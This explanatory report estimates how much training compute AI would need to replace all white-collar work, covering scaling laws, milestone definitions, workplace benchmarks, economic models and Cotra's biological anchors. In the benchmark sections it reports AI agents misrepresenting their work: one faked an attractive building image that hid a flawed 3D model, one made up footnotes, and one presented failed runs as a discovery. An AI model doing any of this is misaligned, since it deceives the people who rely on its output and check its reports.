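# Capability distance and the compute needed to replace all white-collar work

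## What does it mean to measure the distance to a milestone in compute?

Capability distance is how much a future artificial intelligence (AI) system must differ from current ones to reach a stated milestone. One such milestone is full white-collar replacement, when AI can do every task in jobs done mainly at a computer or desk, at least as well and as cheaply as people. Forecasters have often measured this distance in computation, or compute, rather than as a list of missing skills, because AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers have used more compute to train them. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, called the availability of useful compute the most important factor in the field's progress. Forecasters express the distance as a multiple of the compute used to train today's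 models. A system able to do all white-collar work might need ten times as much compute, or a million times as much.

### Counting computation

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are so large, people write them with exponents, and 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. One chip running steadily at 1e15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to perform 1e26 FLOP, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

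Training compute is all the FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. It depends on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter per token. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The approximation then gives roughly 7e25 FLOP.

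Inference compute is the FLOP that a trained model uses when it runs, at about two FLOP per parameter per token. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task rises steeply with the time a human expert would take. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. At Nesov's guessed model size, a job of a million tokens would take about 9e17 FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of the model's training compute. The developer trains the model only once, but every job requires more inference compute. Capability distance normally refers to the compute needed to train a capable enough system, which is separate from the compute needed to run it as a workforce.

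### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help.

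Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on OpenAI's own code. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 2.5 tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, though nobody knows exactly where it is. Reducible loss is the part above that floor.

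A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, model size and data. In pretraining, each tenfold increase in compute usually removes about the same fraction of the reducible loss. If that fraction were 15%, going from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP would cut the reducible loss by 15%, and going from 1e26 to 1e27 would cut the remainder by another 15% but take ten times as much additional compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this pattern to competition between countries, arguing that a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute.

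The distance is counted in orders of magnitude of compute because equal steps on this scale correspond, very roughly, to equal steps of progress. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders and a threefold increase is about half of one.

Compute and capability correspond less closely for finished products than for base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models, found that two teams with the same compute budget can produce models with very different capabilities after further training. But the best performance reliably achievable at a given budget followed a simple S-shaped curve, which stayed stable over time for most tasks, though notably not for mathematical reasoning.

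### The distance formula

Methods improve as well as budgets. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to match the result of an older one. If a 2026 method reaches with 1e24 FLOP what took 1e26 FLOP in some earlier year, efficiency has risen a hundredfold. Multiplying a model's physical training compute by the efficiency gained since a stated reference year gives its effective compute, which is the amount the developer would have needed with that year's algorithms. The distance to a milestone is then

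distance = log10 [ required compute ÷ (compute used now × efficiency gain) ]

where the required compute assumes the algorithms of the reference year, and the efficiency gain runs from that year to the present.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that full white-collar replacement would take 1e30 FLOP with the algorithms of the reference year. Suppose also that current models use 1e26 FLOP and that algorithms have become 100 times as efficient since then. Effective compute is now 1e26 × 100 = 1e28 FLOP. The requirement is 100 times that, so the distance is two orders of magnitude. Developers could cover it with 100 times the hardware, or with ten times the hardware and another tenfold gain in efficiency.

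The most common mistake is to count the same progress twice. If the forecaster's 1e30 already assumed 2026 algorithms, the efficiency gain should be 1, and the distance is four orders of magnitude instead of two. The gain also depends on how it is measured, because a method may be 100 times as efficient by one measure and much less so by another. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering pretraining loss. An efficiency figure based only on loss would not include that gain.

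The distance can also be negative, if current effective compute exceeds the estimated requirement. If AI clearly cannot yet do the work, a negative distance is evidence that the requirement was underestimated or that compute was not the only thing missing. Older estimates can be checked this way.

### What the number takes for granted

Measuring the distance in compute assumes that more compute, used with methods like today's, would eventually reach the milestone. This is the sufficiency assumption. If larger versions of current systems never gain some necessary ability, no finite multiple of compute is enough. The formula gives a number even if the assumption is false, so the assumption needs separate justification.

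Epoch AI's 2023 essay pointed out that researchers had long expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence, but impressive results had repeatedly come only once computing became cheap enough for simple methods to work. It also argued that data would limit progress less than compute. In an efficient training run, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only about ten times the text. This is a reasonable case for expecting larger models to keep improving, but a weaker one for expecting them to improve at every office task, because some tasks may depend on scarce, specialised data, as the essay acknowledged.

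To turn a distance into a date, a forecaster also needs a speed. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, the two orders of magnitude in the invented example would take just under three years. They would take about 20 months if efficiency also tripled every year (an invented figure), and the same distance might take decades if developers ran short of chips or money. Developers can also choose to go slower. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, and Nesov refers to a large pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Such a delay postpones the date without changing the distance. After a developer has trained a capable enough system, employers still have to obtain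 the computing power to run it and reorganise work around it.

### How much compute current models use

The formula also needs a starting point. Until Anthropic disclosed a rough figure in December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at it, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December 4 article, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later stages as well as pretraining, according to a Twitter clarification relayed by backslashN.

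The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the likeliest ones are the models that matter most here. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with more than 1e26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He assumes 3e26 for Fable 5.0. These are informed guesses, and such guesses can be far off. He had estimated the original training of the Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, then cut that by about a factor of four after the disclosure. Estimating is hard partly because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. An 8-bit operation usually takes about half as long as a 16-bit one, yet each counts as one FLOP, and it is unclear which kind Anthropic's figure refers to.

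For other developers, the best public estimates come mainly from Epoch AI, which infers them from hardware, model size or benchmark scores. The largest training run it had documented by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came later, and for that model there is only a chip count. PC Gamer reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia processors. If we assume that each chip sustained between 4e14 and 2e15 FLOP/s for three months, the training run would have used about 3e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP.

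| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8e25 | Low-precision estimate, Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4e25 | Low-precision estimate, Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | 3e26 | Nesov's supposition |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 3e26 to 1.6e27 | Chip count, with assumed speed and duration |

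These figures cover the model's training but leave out the experiments that came before it, which can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

A starting range of 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP seems fair, with most Claude models at or below its lower end. The range is an order of magnitude wide, but some of the error this adds to a measured distance cancels. We know what the Opus 4 models could do, so if Anthropic trained them with a quarter of the compute that Nesov supposed, its methods must have been about four times as efficient as he supposed, and the models' effective compute is unchanged. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms instead of added compute, according to IT之家's report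 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The error doesn't cancel when a forecaster takes the efficiency gain from a general trend and the compute from a particular company, because the two numbers may then describe different models.

### Ways of estimating the requirement

The required compute is by far the least certain term in the formula. Forecasters have approached it in five main ways:

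- Comparison with brains. The human brain already does white-collar work, so its computation, or the computation that evolution performed in producing it, may indicate how much is enough.
- Scaling laws for text prediction. A forecaster extrapolates the fall in loss to the point where a model's writing would be indistinguishable from an expert's over long stretches, and reads off the compute.
- Gaps between degrees of automation. This approach starts from AI that can do a modest share of tasks and asks how much more effective compute would extend it to all of them.
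- Measured trends. Benchmark scores and the length of task that AI can complete have both risen with compute, and a forecaster can project them forward.
- Loss thresholds. Certain abilities have appeared as pretraining loss fell past certain values, so a lower value might mark the milestone.

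## What counts as full white-collar replacement, and how much of it can AI do now?

All five ways of estimating the required compute need a defined endpoint, and forecasters choose different ones. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could still give distances orders of magnitude apart if one is asking about automating AI research and the other about automating every office job.

Company announcements add to the confusion. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do a great deal of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's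 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into two requirements, that a system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do that work without a person directing each step. Other milestones differ in how much breadth and autonomy they require.

### Where forecasters draw the line

| Milestone | What AI must do | Compared with full white-collar replacement |
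|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | Every mental task in every job | Stricter, because it adds the thinking in manual jobs |
| All remote work | Every task a person could do from home | About as strict, but covers a slightly different set of tasks |
| Drop-in remote worker | Join a company as a new remote employee would | Looser on range, stricter on independence |
| Transformative AI | Change the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Looser on range, but requires wide use |
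| Automated AI research | Do all the work of an AI company's researchers | Looser, because it covers one field |

In his model of how quickly AI might advance, Tom Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with thresholds at 20% and 100%. The weights matter only for the 20% threshold, which AI could reach by taking over a few kinds of well-paid work. The 100% threshold covers every cognitive task, so it extends beyond white-collar work to a surgeon's decisions in the operating theatre and an electrician's diagnosis of a fault.

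Epoch AI defines remote work as work that someone can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The definition applies to tasks rather than whole jobs, so it includes record-keeping in a non-desk job such as nursing and excludes a lawyer's court appearances, even though law is mostly desk work. An AI system could therefore do all remote work but not every task in some white-collar jobs.

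A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could take on much as it takes on a new employee. It would use the same software as everyone else, learn how the company operates and remember last month's decisions, and the employer wouldn't have to redesign anything around it. This requires a lot of independence, but a system could qualify by doing typical remote jobs well, even if it couldn't do the hardest ones. Conversely, AI might do every remote task through thousands of specially built set-ups, without any single system that a manager could hire.

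Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world rather than by a list of abilities. AI could have that effect while people still did some office work. It could also have the necessary abilities for years without having the effect, if employers were slow to adopt it.

Automating AI research is the narrowest of these milestones. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks involved, with examples ranging from writing experiment code to deciding which experiment to run next. The work is already digital and AI companies understand it well, so they may automate it before insurance or human resources, for example. Reaching this milestone could shorten the time to the others, but the additional compute it requires is a poor estimate of how much they will require.

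### How much work is at stake

The best-known estimate of how much work people can do remotely comes from a 2020 study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used survey answers in O\*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations, to infer which jobs people can do from home. If most workers in an occupation said they were outdoors every day, for example, or the average worker used email less than once a month, they took that as a sign that people couldn't do the job at home. According to Epoch AI's summary of their results, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and those jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

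Those two figures imply that remote-capable jobs pay about 45% more on average than the rest. If wages measure economic value, an AI system that did every remote-capable job and nothing else would fall just short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with tasks, using the language model GPT-4o to label each one in the database. It classed 34% of tasks as remote, which looks close to the earlier result. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic changed what people accepted as adequate. Doctors, for instance, saw patients by video whom they would normally have met in person. The stricter count is probably the better guide for automation, because many jobs that people could do from home in an emergency include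 some work that they normally do in person.

Epoch AI then estimated what automating all remote work would do to the size of the economy, with a standard formula for combining two kinds of labour:

output = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the amount of remote labour, human or AI, and N is the amount of in-person labour. A is the general level of technology, and α, set at 0.34, is the share of work that is remote. The number ρ reflects how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is low, extra remote labour soon adds little value unless in-person labour grows with it.

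In the pessimistic case σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If r and n are the multiples by which each kind of labour grows, the formula becomes

growth in output = 1 / (0.34/r + 0.66/n)

Suppose AI multiplies remote labour by 1,000, and half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs. Out of every 100 workers, 17 join the 66 who already work in person, so n is 83/66, or 1.26. Output then grows by a factor of about 1.9, in line with the doubling Epoch AI reports. In the optimistic case, σ is 10 and output grows more than tenfold. If the growth takes ten years, the annual rate is about 7% in the first case and more than 25% in the second.

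Epoch AI's author considers the optimistic case more likely, partly because US output fell by only 9.2% in early 2020 while about a third of workers moved home. This is weak evidence, because the same people were doing much the same jobs from home. It shows that many tasks don't need an office, but it is little evidence of whether the economy could use a hundred times as much remote work. Studies of how easily skilled labour replaces unskilled labour are more relevant. Across 72 of them, most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4 after a correction for publication bias, though none of these studies could observe a hundredfold change. The formula also leaves out machines, land and energy, which might run short and limit output, and the inventions that so much extra labour might produce, which could raise it. The range of outcomes matters for the definitions,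 since a tenfold larger economy within a decade would surely count as transformative and a doubling might not.

### Ability, cost and actual replacement

When someone says that AI can automate a task, they may mean that it can do the task, that it can do so more cheaply than a person, or that employers have already given it the task. Full white-collar replacement requires the first two. The third follows after a delay that depends on contracts, regulation, habit and how quickly firms reorganise.

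AI may be able to do a task but be too expensive to use for it, because accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides how accurate an AI system to pay for. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to stop partway and keep people for the difficult cases. The paper applies the model to computer vision (software that interprets images) across 420 tasks in 263 occupations. For a firm acting alone, only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks was worth automating, and most of that saving came from partial automation.

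The result doesn't carry over directly to office work, because the share rises sharply when one AI service spreads its development costs over the whole economy, which is closer to how firms buy language models today. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, although a cheaper model may be good enough for them.

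### Why the last tenth of the work matters

An AI system that can do 90% of a job might seem nine-tenths of the way to replacing the person who does it. Amdahl's law shows why this can be badly wrong. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it applies to any process that people can speed up only in part. If h is the share of the work that must stay human, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

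speed-up = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

| Share that stays human | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

If people still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole by a factor of ten at most. Making the AI 1,000 times as fast as people instead of 100 times adds little, while cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the limit to 100. The number of people available still limits output at 90% automation, but at 100% the limit is how many AI workers the world's computers can run. Epoch AI's pessimistic case uses the same equation and treats in-person work as the part that can't be sped up. That part is 66% before anyone changes jobs, so the limit is 1/0.66, or about 1.5.

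The law treats h as fixed, but in practice nobody knows its value. Records of how people spend their time don't measure the minimum time the work needs, so h may be smaller than it looks. It may also be larger, because checking and correcting an AI system's output is human work too.

The part of a job that stays human can also be hard to predict. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives podcast preparation as an example. If AI wrote better questions than the staff do, the hard part would become understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups in a live conversation. Someone who described the job as writing questions would predict its automation too early.

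### How AI performs on real work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. There are 30 for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published five from each, or 220. According to Gizmodo, professionals from the same field compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from 2025, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By early 2026 the best model's share had reached roughly 74%.

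On this measure AI has passed the average expert, yet Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that its economic effects remained muted. The test's design partly explains the difference, because each task in the original GDPval gives the model a single attempt at a self-contained assignment, with no colleagues to consult and no revisions. The Decoder reported OpenAI's finding that models finished these tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but those figures cover only running the model, not human review or integration. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 from longer workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier.

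The Remote Labor Index sets a much higher standard. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, says professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Human evaluators open the AI's files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least equal to the freelancer's work.

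When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Evaluators scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the rest, its score would still have been 14.6%.

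Some of this rise came from changes in how the models were run. The newer agents used a second AI system that reviewed the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Even so, a more than sixfold increase in about nine months is fast. The July round came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the current figure is probably higher. The index also includes a lot of visual and audio work, which makes it harder for AI than a sample of ordinary office jobs would be.

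The budgets allow a rough cost comparison. The 240 projects were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. When Fable 5 succeeded, it cost at most a quarter of that. But a client who tried it on every project and used the whole budget each time would have spent about $930 per acceptable result, not counting the cost of checking the work. AI is much cheaper only if the client can tell in advance which projects it will get right.

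The client also cannot leave the checking to another AI system. When the index's developers tried AI judges, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times the one human judges gave it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see the fault.

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, which gives a closer view of a single workplace. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed at all of them:

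- Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rebuilt a web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still preferred to start again from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, tried to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, part of a publishing job that takes Ho about two hours. It copied the main text and then made up the footnotes.

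Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the web interface by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028. He expected to keep his job for some years after that, because he would switch to tasks that AI still did badly.

Epoch AI later turned this into a larger test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded six models on five kinds of work against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a discovery about the models. The agents did better at coding and data analysis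 than at tasks that depend on judgment.

A model that meets 65% of requirements may still be far from finishing a job. If a task has ten requirements and success on each is independent, a model that meets each one 65% of the time would meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and models probably fail the same difficult ones repeatedly, so the true success rate could be higher or lower. Still, a score can rise for a long time before anyone hands over the work, and models could then become reliable enough at many tasks at about the same time.

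AI has already crossed that threshold on one task, basic chart-making. Epoch dropped the exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

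| Test | Sample | Standard for success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 published tasks from 44 occupations | As good as or better than an expert's work | About 74% | Early 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, 218 of them scored | A client would accept it | 16.1% | July 2026 |
| Ho's own tasks | Three tasks | He would use the result | None | February 2026 |
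| Epoch's staff work | Five kinds of task | Meets every requirement for an employee | 65% of requirements | October 2026 |

Scores on narrower workplace tests are rising quickly. AutomationBench measures whether a model can carry out multi-step business workflows. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% for that model, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But test designers can also keep finding harder tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. When the benchmark launched in November, the best model scored 12%.

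None of these percentages measures the share of white-collar work that AI can do, because no test samples office work in proportion to the time people spend on it. The difference between 74% and 16% comes mostly from the choice of tasks and the standard for success. Together, the results suggest that current models can often match an expert on a single, well-specified piece of work, can complete a minority of whole projects, and can't yet replace an employee at the one organisation that has checked closely. Current models clearly fall short of the strict definition of full white-collar replacement, but whether they meet OpenAI's definition depends on how one reads "most".

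### What employment figures can show

Employment data measure the third threshold, actual replacement, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is consistent with AI doing some of the simpler tasks that firms used to give to junior staff. Employers may also be hiring less because they expect AI to improve, or because it helps experienced workers get more done. Neither of these reasons would require AI to be able to do a junior employee's whole job.

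Economy-wide figures can at least rule out large-scale replacement so far. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. By Dingel and Neiman's count of remote-capable jobs, replacing a tenth of the people in them would have added nearly four percentage points to unemployment if those people were all still looking for work. Displaced workers who found other jobs or stopped looking wouldn't show up in that rate. Low unemployment also doesn't show that AI is unable to do the work, because AI could match people at a task for years before most employers reorganised around it.

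## Can the human brain or evolution tell us how much compute is enough?

One of the five ways to estimate the required compute is to compare it with the brain, a physical system whose operations people can try to count. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

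Such a model would raise the economy's growth rate about tenfold. Cotra expected it to do this either by automating many kinds of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. A 2022 explainer from Epoch AI suggests that she would probably have used the same anchors for a somewhat different milestone. The anchors concern what it takes to match a person, so her figures apply reasonably well to office work.

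### How much computation a brain performs

Cotra started from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's speed in FLOP/s.

The most direct way to estimate the brain's compute is to count the signals that pass between its cells. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. Nobody knows how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal. If it takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain's total is between 1e13 and 2e17 FLOP/s. Another method starts with neural tissue whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole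 brain.

Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit, it takes at most 7e21 FLOP/s. The remaining method bases its estimate on how much information brain cells can send one another.

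In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. One modern AI chip runs at about that speed. If he is right, the hardware to run a human-level mind is already fairly cheap, and we lack the software. His figure doesn't cover the compute needed to train that software.

### A lifetime of learning

The simplest way to get a training figure is to treat growing up as the brain's training run. Cotra allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

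1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system of 2019. Cotra thought the figure was much too low, mainly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading and was still far less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution built in, such as a rough idea of what faces look like. She raised the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, to 1e27 FLOP, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary.

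She then assigned less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because if AlphaStar's compute had been enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model by then. She set the probability of requirements below 1e23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for larger values. This raised the lifetime median to about 1e28 FLOP.

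### Brain-sized networks, genomes and worms

Cotra gave most of the weight to a different approach, which takes the size of the model from the brain and the amount of training from experience with neural networks. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

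Cotra assumed that a human-designed model would need about ten times the brain's computation, so F is 1e16. From the usual ratio of FLOP to parameters in neural networks, she put P at about 3e14, close to the number of synapses. A model of that size needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 examples, or about 6.5e14. If each one takes 8.8 hours of experience, or about 32,000 seconds, the total is

1e16 × 3.2e4 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

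Cotra drew each quantity from a wide range instead of a single value, and her median for this case was lower, at 3e34. She repeated the estimate with much shorter and much longer horizons, which gives three of the six anchors.

The genome anchor uses the same F but replaces the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that build brains rather than specifying each of the brain's connections, and researchers might be able to do something similar. The horizon is between one and 32 years, because natural selection takes about a generation to act on a change. The median is 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She also calculated that, if the genome anchor were right, it would cost a few million dollars to train a model smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new video games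 as fast as people do. She estimated that it would cost $200 million with an ordinary network. Nobody had trained such a model, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra took the typical animal over that time to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 1e21 of them were alive at any moment:

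1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The worms contribute the most to Cotra's sum because there are so many of them. The 7 billion people in the sum, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, total about 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 1e25.

| Anchor | Experience needed per training example | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 1e28 | 5% |
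| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | Not used | No estimate | 10% |

The combined distribution is extremely wide. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so the median is roughly 3e34 FLOP. The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and she acknowledged that they rest on intuitions that vary between people.

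To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra projected how quickly compute would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it and how fast algorithms would improve. According to Epoch AI, this gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. The median was 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her most conservative ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

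### Why the wait for feedback matters so much

In Cotra's formula, compute is proportional to the horizon, H, so a horizon a thousand times as long needs a thousand times as much compute with the same model and number of examples. Going from one second to 32 years multiplies compute by a billion, and Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

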